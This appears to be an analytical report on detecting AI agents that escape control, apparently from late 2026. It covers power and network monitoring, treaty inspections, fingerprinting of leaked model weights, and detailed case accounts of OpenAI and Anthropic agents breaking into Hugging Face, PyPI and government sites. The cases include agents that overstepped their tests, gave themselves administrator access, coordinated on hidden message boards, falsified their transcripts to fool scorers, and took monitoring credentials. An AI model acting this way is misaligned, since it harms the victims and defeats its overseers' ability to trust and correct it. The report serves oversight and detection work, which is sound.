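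There seem to be no published measurements of normal variation in power use at a site this large, but smaller systems give some idea. In their study of site meters, Kimpson and colleagues cite evidence that changes in temperature shift the speed of a training run by 1–2% over a day. If power moved in proportion, the laboratory's load would drift by 10 to 20 MW, or about 6 to 11 times what the agents use. The fast swings are larger, with power in the simulated training runs dropping by about 30% whenever the chips stop to exchange results.

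The agents would also fit easily within the site's spare capacity. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study of cloud data centres that found about 3% of rated power to spare during training and 21% during inference. At the laboratory's scale, those margins would be 30 MW and 210 MW. They suggest that an operator could run the agents without new power equipment, though they don't measure how much a load varies.

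Better instruments do not solve the problem. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates the largest amount of hidden computing that a power record cannot exclude. With the power record alone, the worst-case figure from tests on Nvidia A100 chips was 116% of the machine's declared capacity, so the record excluded very little. With the highest level of access studied, the figure fell to 5.9%, which is still about 33 times the agents' share of the laboratory's power. Power and computing capacity are not quite the same quantity, but the gap is too large for that to matter much.

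A longer observation would average out the one-second swings, but not the slower changes caused by the weather, demand or the laboratory's work schedule. A more basic problem is that the 1.8 MW may not be extra load, because the same chips would probably have been running something else if the agents had stayed under control.

As a rough guide, an event would need to add more than 20 MW to stand out from a daily drift of 1–2% in the site's power use. That would take over 13,000 agents at 1.5 kW each, running on chips that would otherwise have been idle. Even then, an observer would know only that the site had been busier than usual.

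The laboratory's response might be easier to notice than the incident. If managers cut the power to stop the agents, the load could fall by hundreds of megawatts within minutes, and the grid operator would see it. An outsider with access to grid data could ask what had happened. But data centres also shut down for faults and maintenance, so a sudden drop would justify investigation without proving that there had been an incident.

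### Instruments agreed by treaty

States could agree to let each other see more. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check an AI agreement. The three technical ones are security features in the chips, taps on the network, and power meters or other physical sensors. The other three depend on people, through whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Site inspections could support all six. No treaty now in force appears to require any of these checks for AI.

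| Instrument | What it would record | Does it exist in 2026? | How a state could withhold the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip records | Programs each chip ran, memory contents, power and temperature | Partly: basic security features exist, but tamper-resistant monitoring does not | Keep the records in the laboratory, or alter them if the chips are insecure |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips, or in and out of the site | As designs; few if any have faced serious tests | Refuse to produce the data needed to interpret the record |
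| Power sensors | Current or power, many times a second | As experiments on single chips and simulations of whole sites | Refuse access, or corrupt the recordings used for comparison |
| Inspections | Chip counts, camera footage, documents and interviews | Yes, as a method | Delay or refuse entry, or exclude secret areas |

On-chip records could contain the most detail. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers placing a secure processor beside each AI chip to read the chip's memory and the instructions sent to it. A snapshot of memory might include the commands the laboratory's agents were writing. But in November 2026, Kimpson and colleagues wrote in their paper on covert compute that such monitoring still required tamper-resistant connections and trustworthy firmware that did not exist.

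A network tap looks like the best instrument for the invented case, because the agents had to send data out to enter a foreign company's network. Copying the model weights to another site over a network would also involve sending data out. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would hash all traffic in and out of a data centre and record the time. A hash is a short code computed from the data. It does not reveal the content, but anyone who later obtains the data can check whether it matches the hash.

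Under this design, the operator would later have to show that its declared work accounts for the traffic. This would expose undeclared computing, but the agents' work was declared, so the laboratory might be able to match every message to an authorised run without the verifier learning that some were part of a break-in. An inspector allowed to read the messages could find out. States are unlikely to grant that access freely, because the traffic could also contain military secrets or the model itself, and most proposals try to keep such material from inspectors.

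Inspections need no new technology, and Scher and Thiergart think they could begin immediately if states allowed physical access. There is also precedent for keeping inspectors on site. According to Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed them full time at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. A resident inspector might notice staff working through the night or a sudden shutdown, while one who arrived a month later would depend on documents and interviews.

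All of these records would originate in the state with something to hide. That state could claim that the relevant machines were military and outside the agreement, or refuse to cooperate. The Chemical Weapons Convention is meant to prevent this by allowing short-notice "challenge" inspections of any facility in a member state, with no right of refusal, but Scher reports that no state has ever used the provision. A similar clause for AI would help only if some government were prepared to invoke it, probably based on evidence from other sources.

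Refusing inspection would still have consequences. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors could presume a violation when a state does not cooperate, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, or that a treaty could make non-cooperation itself a violation. Either approach would give other governments a public fact to act on. The refusal would not show that agents had escaped, because a state might also keep inspectors out just to protect a valuable model.

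A treaty could limit later tampering by requiring the hashes from a network tap to be sent abroad as soon as the device makes them. The state could still refuse to hand over the traffic. But if a later government released the laboratory's logs, or an employee leaked them, outsiders could check them against hashes the laboratory could not have changed.

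## Looking for leaked or stolen model weights

A laboratory cannot take back its model weights once a copy is on someone else's computers, so the copy could turn up years after the incident. Somebody may post the weights publicly, where anyone can download and examine them. A thief, such as a foreign intelligence service, may keep them secret and run the model privately. Or the model itself, working as an agent, may copy its weights to an outside computer. Only a public leak is easy for outsiders to notice. In the other two cases, even the laboratory may not know that a second copy exists.

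As of December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a leading model's weights being secretly stolen, or of a model copying itself out of its developer's control. This is only weak evidence that neither has happened, because both would be hard to notice and the victim would have little reason to announce them. The best-documented cases of weights getting out are two public leaks.

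### The LLaMA and Mistral leaks

In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a language model, to researchers it approved case by case. Soon afterwards a user of 4chan, an anonymous message board, posted a link that let anyone download the model, according to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. Detecting the leak took no special instruments, and confirming the files' origin was almost as easy because many outsiders already had an official copy. The researcher Matthew Di Ferrante compared the leaked files with Meta's and told The Verge that they matched.

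Meta nearly acknowledged the leak within about a week. It said that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and refused to answer The Verge's questions about where the files came from. But it was also asking websites to remove them as an unauthorised distribution of its property, which implied that they came from Meta. A U.S. Senate (2023) letter of 6 June, asking Meta how it had assessed the risk of releasing LLaMA, still put "leak" in quotation marks.

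The Mistral leak took more work to identify. Around 28 January 2024, a user named "Miqu Dev" posted a model called miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. VentureBeat reports that users noticed the model expected prompts in the same format as those of Mistral, a French AI company, and scored nearly as well as GPT-4, then the leading model, on one benchmark. Some guessed that "Miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized". Quantising a model means storing its weights as less precise numbers so that it runs on weaker hardware.

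Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the leak on 31 January, a date given by TechBriefly (2024). He wrote that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked a quantised and watermarked copy of an old model, and said Mistral had built the model by retraining Meta's Llama 2. The acknowledgment took about three days. Mensch seems to have been relaxed about the leak, and apparently commented on the post, suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution".

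Mistral had little to lose by admitting the leak, because the model was old, a customer's employee was to blame, and the publicity was flattering. A government laboratory would have much less to gain from admitting one.

### How to tell whether one model came from another

Model fingerprinting tests whether a suspect model derives from a known one. An investigator can compare the two models' weights, compare their answers to chosen prompts, or look for a mark that the owner planted.

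Comparing weights gives the strongest evidence. A model's weights start as random numbers, and training adjusts them without erasing every trace of where they began. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed et al., 2025) describes a test based on the arbitrary order of a model's hidden units, the small internal components that process its inputs. The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other. If both models come from the same ancestor, the first unit tends to pair with the first, the second with the second, and so on, whereas the pairing is random if the models started from separate random numbers. The test measures how far the pairing in each layer departs from random, then combines the layers into a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the models were unrelated.

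Zhu and colleagues tried this on all 210 pairs of 21 open-weight models and correctly identified the 69 related pairs. The p-values for related pairs were below 10^-307, too small for the computer to represent normally. The test still worked on a model that had been fine-tuned (trained further after it was finished) on 750 billion tokens, or fragments of text, equal to 37.5% of the original training budget. It also raised no false alarm on two models that the team had trained on the same data from different random starts.

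The same test linked Miqu to Llama 2, which supports Mensch's account. But it could not show that Mistral had made Miqu, because Mistral had not published the original model for comparison. Outsiders still relied on the prompt format and Mensch's statement to attribute Miqu to Mistral.

Someone can disguise a copied model by rearranging its weights without changing its answers, which defeats the simple version of the test. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a more robust version. It gives no exact p-value, but it separated related from unrelated models in every case they tried, even after they retrained individual layers from scratch. *SELF* (2025) reports that another weight-based method still recognised a Llama 2 model after fine-tuning had badly damaged the model's performance.

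Outsiders cannot test stolen weights directly if the thief keeps them secret, but they can query the model if the thief offers it as an online service. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) describes methods based on a model's outputs as less reliable than methods based on its weights, because the outputs vary more.

*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) improves on earlier attempts. It puts 3,000 multiple-choice exam questions to the original model and looks for distinctive mistakes. The model must choose the same wrong answer when the options are reordered and prefer it by a clear margin, and an unrelated model must rarely choose it. The best 40 questions become the fingerprint. The investigator puts them to the suspect model and counts the mistakes it shares with the original, much as a teacher spots copied homework. In one example, a model derived from the original gave the same answer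 as the original to 39 of the 40 questions, while a separately trained model did so for 10.

In *Stemma*, Zhang and colleagues tested 770 pairs of models and caught 87.8% of the related pairs, with a false positive rate of 1%. Four older methods caught between 7% and 19%. Much of that gap came from differences in prompt format. When every model got prompts in the same plain format, the best older method caught 81.6% and *Stemma* caught 89.8%. All the models were small by current standards, with at most 14 billion parameters, and nobody was trying to evade the test.

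Even with a false positive rate of 1%, an investigator who screened 1,000 unrelated online models would expect to wrongly flag about ten as possibly stolen. Zhang and colleagues say that a match should not be the sole basis for an accusation.

*CertClaim* (2026) reported mixed results on a more recent system, GPT-6.1 Sol working as a coding agent. It tested several methods for checking whether a service was running the model it advertised, rather than whether anyone had stolen the model. False positive rates ranged from 0% to 66.7% depending on the method. The best method caught all 42 substituted models and wrongly flagged none of the 36 honest services, but with so few honest services in the test, its actual false positive rate could still be almost 10%.

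Before releasing or storing a model, the owner can mark it by adding a pattern to its weights or training it to respond in an unusual way to certain prompts, then later look for that mark in a suspect model. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that marks in the weights were an effective way to trace a stolen copy and required few resources. An owner who marked each customer's copy differently could also tell whose had leaked. Mensch's remark that the Miqu copy was watermarked suggests that Mistral did something similar, although he did not say whether the mark had led the company to the customer.

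### Fine-tuning, distillation and deliberate disguise

The better fingerprinting methods can handle ordinary fine-tuning, but it is harder to assess whether a fingerprint would survive deliberate attempts to remove it. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) points out that claims of robustness usually cover only simple fine-tuning or changes to the model's instructions, not such attempts. A state that had stolen a model would have the motive and the staff to try to remove its fingerprint.

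Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. The new model can learn much of the original's behaviour without containing any of its weights, so Zhu and colleagues' test counts the two as independent. Some marks planted in the original do carry over to the new model. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) describes a new kind of mark that identified distilled copies of a three-billion-parameter model even when only 5% of the training examples came from the subject area that carried the mark. Five earlier kinds of mark failed in every distillation test.

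A mark that survives distillation helps an owner protect a product, but it makes theft harder to prove. A match could mean that someone stole the weights, or only that someone collected the model's answers through an ordinary account and trained another model on them. Zhang and colleagues likewise count distilled models as related to the original. An investigator would need the suspect model's weights to distinguish theft from distillation.

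### No match without a reference copy

All of these methods compare a suspect model with something already known. Zhu and colleagues' method requires the original model's weights, Zhang and colleagues' method requires querying the original and reading its internal scores, and searching for a planted mark requires a description of the mark. Outsiders would normally have none of these for a secret state model.

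Suppose that a few months after the five-day incident at the invented laboratory, a strong model of unknown origin appears online. An investigator could compare it with every open-weight model. A match would show which model it was built from, as it did for Miqu, but thousands of developers might have started from the same public weights. If nothing matched, the model could have come from the laboratory or from any company that keeps its weights private. Neither result would force the government to respond.

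An insider could supply a reference without smuggling out the whole model. Forty questions and the model's answers would fit on a few sheets of paper, and anyone with access to the suspect model could ask it the same questions and compare its answers. Outsiders would still need some reason to believe the list came from the laboratory. The government might also supply a reference by accident, for example by later releasing a related model to the public.

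A match against a reference copy does fairly well on the three tests. Others can repeat the comparison if they can query both models. Most people would get little from a p-value, but they can understand two models sharing 39 of 40 unusual answers. Attribution is only partial, because the match identifies the model but not who is running it.

### How long a transfer takes and who could see it

Investigators might instead look for the weights as they are being sent out. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte (TB), or 8 trillion bits. A connection of 10 billion bits a second (10 Gbit/s) could send it in about 13 minutes. At 100 million bits a second (100 Mbit/s), it would take about 22 hours.

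These are upper bounds for someone using the whole connection, because Brown and colleagues found that a thief could make the file far smaller. Someone trying not to attract attention might send it more slowly. In the invented case, sending the full file over five days would have required an average of only about 19 Mbit/s, which is slower than many home internet connections.

The laboratory would be best placed to detect a leak or theft, because it can record which programs open the weight file and how much data leaves each machine. The network company carrying the traffic could see how much data had moved and between which addresses, but encryption would hide the contents. The company hosting the receiving computer would have a similar view. An intelligence agency might notice the transfer if it were already watching one of these organizations. A journalist or an academic would usually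 see nothing, and would have to persuade one of the others to share its records.

Even someone with the records might overlook the transfer. A 10 Gbit/s connection can carry 108 TB in a day, so the whole file would use less than 1% of its daily capacity. AI laboratories also have innocent reasons to move large files, such as making backups or transferring training data. If an employee carried the weights out on a pocket-sized drive, there would be no network traffic to find.

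The copy is just as hard to detect once it is running. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the full file needs at least 13 of them. They would draw roughly 13 kilowatts, far too little for satellites to spot. A runaway model would still have to get access to those chips, and their owner might notice the unexplained load or the bill. A state that had stolen the weights would run them on its own chips.

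### Proving that nothing left

The question of missing weights came up in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* reported that they had first moved through OpenAI's own research environment, so it was reasonable to ask what else they had reached. A Substack essay, *…but have the weights left the server?*, called on people to demand that OpenAI show that the model had not copied itself to a computer elsewhere, and to make the same demand after every escape.

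According to the essay, self-copying did not seem very likely, but the public should not have to rely on that impression when the developer could produce evidence. The essay's standard is enough evidence to convince independent experts, which is more modest than proof that no copying happened, since proving a negative might be impossible.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) says that Claude, the company's AI model, did not "exfiltrate itself" in any of the three break-ins Anthropic had found. The company had reviewed the transcripts of 141,006 test runs, six of which were involved in the break-ins. It also said that the tests ran on separate infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems. It was discussing an outside review by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and METR would have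 access to all the transcripts.

The separation is the more persuasive part of this evidence, because an agent cannot copy files it has no access to, whereas a transcript review could miss something among so many runs. But Anthropic had also believed that the test machines had no internet access, when a misconfiguration had connected them. An outside reviewer should therefore test whether the weights were out of reach rather than rely on the network diagram. The claim also covers only the three incidents, so it does not rule out that the weights were copied out some other way.

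A stronger case would combine several kinds of record. Access logs could show that no unexpected program had opened the weight file, and traffic records could show that too little data had left to include a complete copy. For example, if a server had sent out 10 gigabytes in total and the smallest usable copy was 50 gigabytes, the model could not have left through that server. Brown and colleagues cite a proposal to limit servers' uploads to roughly what customers need, which would make this argument easier to use. The argument gets weaker as compression improves, because the smallest usable copy keeps shrinking.

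Outsiders would also need to know that nobody had edited the records afterwards. A developer could address this by sending hashes of its logs to an independent body as the logs were created, as in the proposals for network taps. This would still not be proof, since it would not cover weights carried out on a portable drive, but it would narrow down how the weights could have left.

The government in the invented case could not offer any of this evidence without revealing that its agents had escaped. It also might not know whether any weights had left, particularly if the laboratory had kept poor logs during the five days. It could then truthfully tell its own ministers that it had no evidence of weights leaving.

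## Finding AI agents in the networks they enter

In the hypothetical case, an outsider has to rely on the foreign company having noticed the agents in its network. The break-ins of 2026 give a rough idea of how likely that is. Hugging Face caught OpenAI's agents within days and could tell that they were AI agents, but not whose they were. Several other victims didn't know about the break-ins until the developer contacted them.

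### What Hugging Face saw

The intrusion began on Saturday 11 July 2026 and ended on Monday 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, dates the discovery to "earlier this week", so the company found the intrusion at most about four days after the agents got in. Its alarm system, which uses a language model to sort security warnings, had linked several that belonged together. Hugging Face also announced improvements, including an alert that reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed the company down.

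Hugging Face then had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried leading commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines, and says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. A smaller victim, or a journalist with a leaked copy of similar logs, might be unable to do this analysis.

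Hugging Face also had evidence that few victims can expect. In a later technical account, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the company describes reconstructing about 17,600 actions from logs the agents had left on an outside computing service. It matched these with its own platform logs and decrypted most of the material the agents had encrypted. This gave it something close to an operator's record for part of the attack.

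Most of the 17,600 actions failed, according to Fortune (2026). Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the technical account, noticed that the agents ran destructive commands on the company's cloud systems only as simulations. This limited the damage, but it also meant that no sudden outage would have revealed the agents.

Hugging Face correctly recognised the activity as the work of AI agents, because many thousands of actions had come from a swarm of short-lived computing environments, faster than people could have managed. But this pattern didn't show who was running the agents. The company wrote on 16 July that it did not know which model was responsible, and suggested either a commercial model that someone had tricked into ignoring its safeguards or an open-weight model with no restrictions. OpenAI was running the agents itself to test their hacking ability, and most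 of them used a research model that it never meant to release.

### The warnings OpenAI had

OpenAI had far more information than Hugging Face but took longer to understand it. OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published on 26 August, describes three occasions before the break-in when the company's staff saw part of the problem.

In late May an internal team noticed an agent posting on an improvised message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. The board was inside Artifactory, a server that let agents install software without going online. Agents that were supposed to work alone had started leaving each other notes there. In early July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the board or understand why it mattered.

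On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged a scan of OpenAI's internal research network. Staff traced the scan to a test called ExploitGym, in which models try to exploit security flaws. They also found that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue. Scanning a network is fairly normal in a hacking test, which may be why the scan did not alarm them.

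The agents' activity then overloaded Artifactory, which stopped working late on 4 July. The next day staff discovered that agents had given themselves administrator access. OpenAI took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, built a replacement and told the software's maker about the flaw. It restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the public internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July.

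Staff had treated the July compromise mainly as a software flaw, which they fixed. But the agents still had the same tasks, some of which were impossible to complete as intended, and they soon found another flaw. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It also says its current system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but it is much easier to design an alarm for an incident after it has happened.

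On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted the company as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its own data. (*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) puts this a day earlier.) OpenAI's agents had finished their attack four days before.

On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool detected unusual use of internal accounts by agents that were now breaking into the company's own infrastructure. OpenAI says this activity played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. While staff were investigating it, they found that agents had stored files in an account on an outside storage service, and that some of the files contained Hugging Face credentials. OpenAI therefore discovered its responsibility partly by luck, and might have taken much longer to do so if its agents had not broken into its own systems.

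### How the two companies made the connection

On 20 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again, this time to have the credentials cancelled. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own intruder. It also said that during its investigation it had come across the hostname (network name) of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the storage account that OpenAI had just found.

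The same credentials, server and storage account appeared in records that the two companies had kept separately. Any one of these matches might have had an innocent explanation, since two thieves can hold the same leaked credentials, for example, but all three together were harder to explain that way. OpenAI told Hugging Face that its own agents were probably responsible, and said so publicly on 21 July.

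Accounts differ on when OpenAI knew it was responsible. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* (2026) reports that, according to two people who spoke to Reuters, OpenAI realised this only after Hugging Face's post of 16 July. If they meant that same day, OpenAI waited four days before telling the victim. OpenAI says it made the connection only when it contacted Hugging Face about the credentials, an account that Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) also reported. The customer enquiry of 17 July fits OpenAI's account better, because a company that already knew it was responsible would have had little reason to ask. Only OpenAI's internal messages could establish when it knew.

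OpenAI's first public statement made the company look better than the later report did. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". This fairly describes the alert on 19 July, but by then Hugging Face had already stopped the attack, reconstructed much of it and disclosed it publicly. An investigator who read only OpenAI's first statement could easily have concluded that the company's monitoring had caught the break-in.

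### Could Hugging Face have named OpenAI alone?

Hugging Face could probably have come to strongly suspect OpenAI by itself, but not safely accused it. It had the hostname of an OpenAI server, but it also knew that the intruders had attacked through other people's computers. One belonged to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. Modal's technology chief confirmed that the customer had been hacked, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). OpenAI could therefore have been another victim whose server the intruders had used. The worried enquiry on 17 July would have supported that explanation.

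Another clue was that the intruders downloaded private data belonging to CyberGym, a set of hacking tests for AI models. An ordinary criminal would have little use for this data, but someone whose model was taking such a test might. The download would have pointed to the organisations that test AI models on hacking, which include developers, universities, security companies and government institutes.

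Hugging Face had already reported the break-in to law enforcement, so if OpenAI had said nothing, the next step would have been up to the police. Investigators could have demanded records from Modal, OpenAI and the storage company, and the hostname gave them a reason to do so. They would probably have traced the break-in to OpenAI, though perhaps not before it had deleted important evidence. On 20 July OpenAI preserved the agents' publicly accessible files on the storage service and then had them removed, but an operator trying to hide the incident could have had them removed without keeping a copy.

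The government in the invented case would be much harder to expose in this way. Police in the victim's country could not compel another country's national laboratory to produce its logs, and the laboratory would have no need to contact the victim about stolen credentials. The victim might never learn more than Hugging Face knew on 16 July, when Hugging Face could only describe an attack by unknown AI agents and ask its users to change their passwords.

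Runaway agents may be a little easier to trace to a government than its own hackers are. OpenAI let two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examine the agents' records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), their report, estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many of the agents wanted to cover their tracks, but in every case the reviewers saw, they were trying to fool an automated scorer that would mark their test, not to hide their operator from human investigators. A state's own hackers would normally avoid attacking from a computer that anyone could trace to their government, but runaway agents from a state laboratory might use one because it was there.

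### Break-ins that the victims missed

OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic to begin a review on 23 July, and by the next day Anthropic had found Claude's three break-ins. The earliest dated from April, so evidence of it had been in Anthropic's files for at least 12 weeks before the review.

Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July. The two it reached had not noticed anything, and it was still trying to contact the third when it published its findings on 30 July. In the most serious case, agents in four runs of the same test broke into a company whose web address matched a fictional target's name. They took credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another case, a research model scanned about 9,000 targets before it broke into one company's application.

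These break-ins involved only a handful of runs and used basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords. Hugging Face could identify its intruder as a swarm of agents because the swarm was enormous. A company that found traces of Anthropic's four runs would probably have blamed an ordinary criminal, if it had investigated at all. Agents that escape in small numbers could therefore leave traces without anyone recognizing them as the work of AI.

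The third incident shows that removing malicious software quickly may not stop an intrusion. Claude published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers download Python code. PyPI's security systems removed it automatically after about an hour. By then 15 systems had run it, including a scanner that a security company used to check new packages for malware. The package sent the company's credentials to Claude, which used them to get further into the company's infrastructure.

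PyPI's systems had correctly detected malware, but there is no sign that anyone connected the package with an AI model until Anthropic told PyPI's staff. Removing bad packages is routine and does not require finding out who wrote them. Investigators may find it worthwhile to search lists of such removals, since some evidence of an AI incident could be filed under malware or spam.

Hugging Face may also have missed earlier activity by AI agents. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated OpenAI training run used login tokens they had found exposed on the internet to create material on Hugging Face's website, including a small program for relaying web requests. OpenAI found no evidence linking this to the July attack. Hugging Face's reconstruction begins on 9 July, and the May activity would have looked to the company much like customers using their own accounts.

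### The Medicare portal and the US government sites

In the Medicare case, the break-in went undetected for 44 to 74 days, OpenAI spent another 10 to 40 days checking what had happened, and the Australian government then took 14 days to tell the public. To shorten such delays, an investigator has to know which one was the problem, because better monitoring would have helped with the first, but only a legal deadline or a leak would have done much about the other two.

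The case also shows how soon a reassuring statement can go out of date. On 28 July, OpenAI said it had found no other activity as severe or as large as the Hugging Face intrusion. Its agent had been in the Medicare portal almost six weeks earlier, but OpenAI did not know that yet. The statement was probably still accurate, since the Medicare break-in was much smaller, but it covered only what OpenAI had reviewed by then.

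On 25 September OpenAI announced that its agents had also accessed two websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, and data from the US Census Bureau. According to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* (2026), the information was public and OpenAI found no sign that the agents had used SEC credentials or changed anything there. It is debatable whether reading public pages should count as an incident, but website owners are least likely to notice this kind of activity, because an agent reading a public page leaves much the same log entry as any other visitor.

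OpenAI found the SEC and Census visits in its own review, while Transluce exposed the failed attempt on the Education Department's website.

| Event | First detector | Delay before detection | First public statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude breaks into three organisations, earliest case in April | Anthropic | At least 85 days for the earliest case | Anthropic, 30 July |
| Claude's malicious package on PyPI (part of the same three cases) | PyPI's automatic systems, as malware; Anthropic, as an AI incident | About an hour as malware; unclear as an AI incident | Anthropic, 30 July |
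| OpenAI agents misuse Hugging Face accounts, 26 May | Apparently OpenAI, in its investigation after July | Unclear, at most 92 days | OpenAI, by 26 August |
| OpenAI agent enters the Medicare portal, 18 June | OpenAI | 44 to 74 days | Australia's prime minister, 24 September |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Hugging Face | Up to about 4 days | Hugging Face, 16 July, without naming a culprit; OpenAI, 21 July |
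| OpenAI agents visit SEC and Census sites | OpenAI | Unclear | OpenAI, 25 September |
| OpenAI agents try to hack the Education Department's site | Transluce, as far as is known | Unclear | Transluce, September |

An average delay calculated from this table would be misleading because the table includes only cases that somebody found and published. It therefore omits incidents with the longest delays, such as one from 2026 that comes to light in 2029. The table also can't be used to work out what share of victims notice a break-in, because a victim who never notices appears in it only if the developer or a third party discloses the incident.

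The table also depends heavily on two companies that searched their own records and published what they found, although Google and Meta have disclosed cases too. Even OpenAI's list is still growing, with Nolan (2026) reporting further sites on 9 September in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*. The table lists no government as the operator of the agents, so the delays for state incidents could be quite different.

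### Records that the agents falsified

An investigator who gets a developer's logs still has to decide whether to trust them. The usual worry is that the developer has edited them. The agents may also have falsified their own records, as some did in the Hugging Face incident.

Wijk and colleagues studied about 1,300 transcripts, each a record of one agent's run, including its commands, the results it received and the reasoning it wrote down. In at least 96 of them (about 7%), an agent had falsified the transcript, for example by running one command while the transcript showed another. The agents shared the method on their message board. All the falsifications the reviewers found were small, obvious tests. In one, a command that should have printed one word appeared to print another.

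The agents did this because they mistakenly expected the automated scorer to read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. They generally did not try to disguise their written reasoning, and the steps they took to set up the deception remained visible in the transcript. Once the deception was set up, however, an agent could conceal what it was doing. Wijk and colleagues found no case of large or subtle falsification but say they cannot rule it out, and a successful one would be hard to spot.

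OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with 96 falsified transcripts, unless the graders and monitors use a different record from the one the reviewers received. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before it was published and did not check its claims, so their work cannot resolve this discrepancy.

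Most of the transcripts were also missing a little of the agent's activity, partly because the agents' computing environments sometimes restarted. To measure the gaps, the reviewers picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that they had slightly more than 90% of the relevant activity. Some agents tried to cause restarts, which would have erased their recent records, but the reviewers saw no evidence that any had succeeded by 13 July. The transcripts also didn't include times for individual actions, so the reviewers estimated them.

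The three reviewers had far too much material to read themselves. The message board alone had about 1.2 million entries, and many of the transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments. The reviewers spent six days at OpenAI and used roughly $400,000 worth of free computing credit from the company. AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, did most of the reading. The reviewers caught these agents making errors and acknowledge that they might not have noticed if one had lied.

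OpenAI also controlled much of the review. It set the dates that the reviewers could examine, selected the records and could remove anything non-public from the report. In METR's published copy of the report, Wijk and colleagues admit that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting reviewers in affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions. They say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They also praise its staff for being open and supplying more data on request.

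At first the reviewers had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen because they showed signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out this limitation, OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually gave them nearly 1,200 transcripts, in a broader selection that overlapped with the first. The reviewers substantially revised their report as a result. If OpenAI had stopped after the first visit, the public would have had a less complete account and no easy way of knowing what was missing.

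The best check on a developer's logs is a record that neither the developer nor its agents could alter. If a transcript shows an agent waiting while the victim's server log shows it downloading files, either the transcript or the server log is wrong. Hugging Face's logs could allow this comparison, but outsiders would also need OpenAI's. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI to release the agents' records with sensitive parts removed, according to Fortune (2026). On 2 September, Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, complained to OpenAI that it had failed to release the logs he had requested.

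Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, has so far published more useful technical evidence than OpenAI. Forlini (2026) observes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that Hugging Face's account contains code and evidence from its systems, while OpenAI's is almost entirely prose with a timeline at the end. OpenAI also left out the exact instructions it had given the agents.

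Falsified records also weaken the safeguard of sending hashes of logs to an outside body, because a false entry produces just as valid a hash as a true one. Hashes of network traffic taken by a separate device would be safer, because an agent would have to get into that device to falsify them. Even a separate device needs good protection, since on 19 July OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for sensors belonging to the company's own security monitoring tool.

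In the invented case, a later government might open the laboratory's archive in good faith and publish every transcript from the five days. Some entries could be false even if no official had altered them. The foreign company's logs would then be the best way to find out which, but the company would have had no reason to keep them if it never noticed the break-in.

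## Finding AI agents on the public web

The foreign company in the invented case might never notice the agents in its network. But agents can also leave traces on public websites, where an investigator can find them without the victim's help. The strongest evidence of this is DseWiki, the German-language wiki that OpenAI's agents used as a message board in the spring and early summer of 2026. Outside researchers found thousands of the agents' messages and correctly suspected OpenAI.

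### What happened on DseWiki

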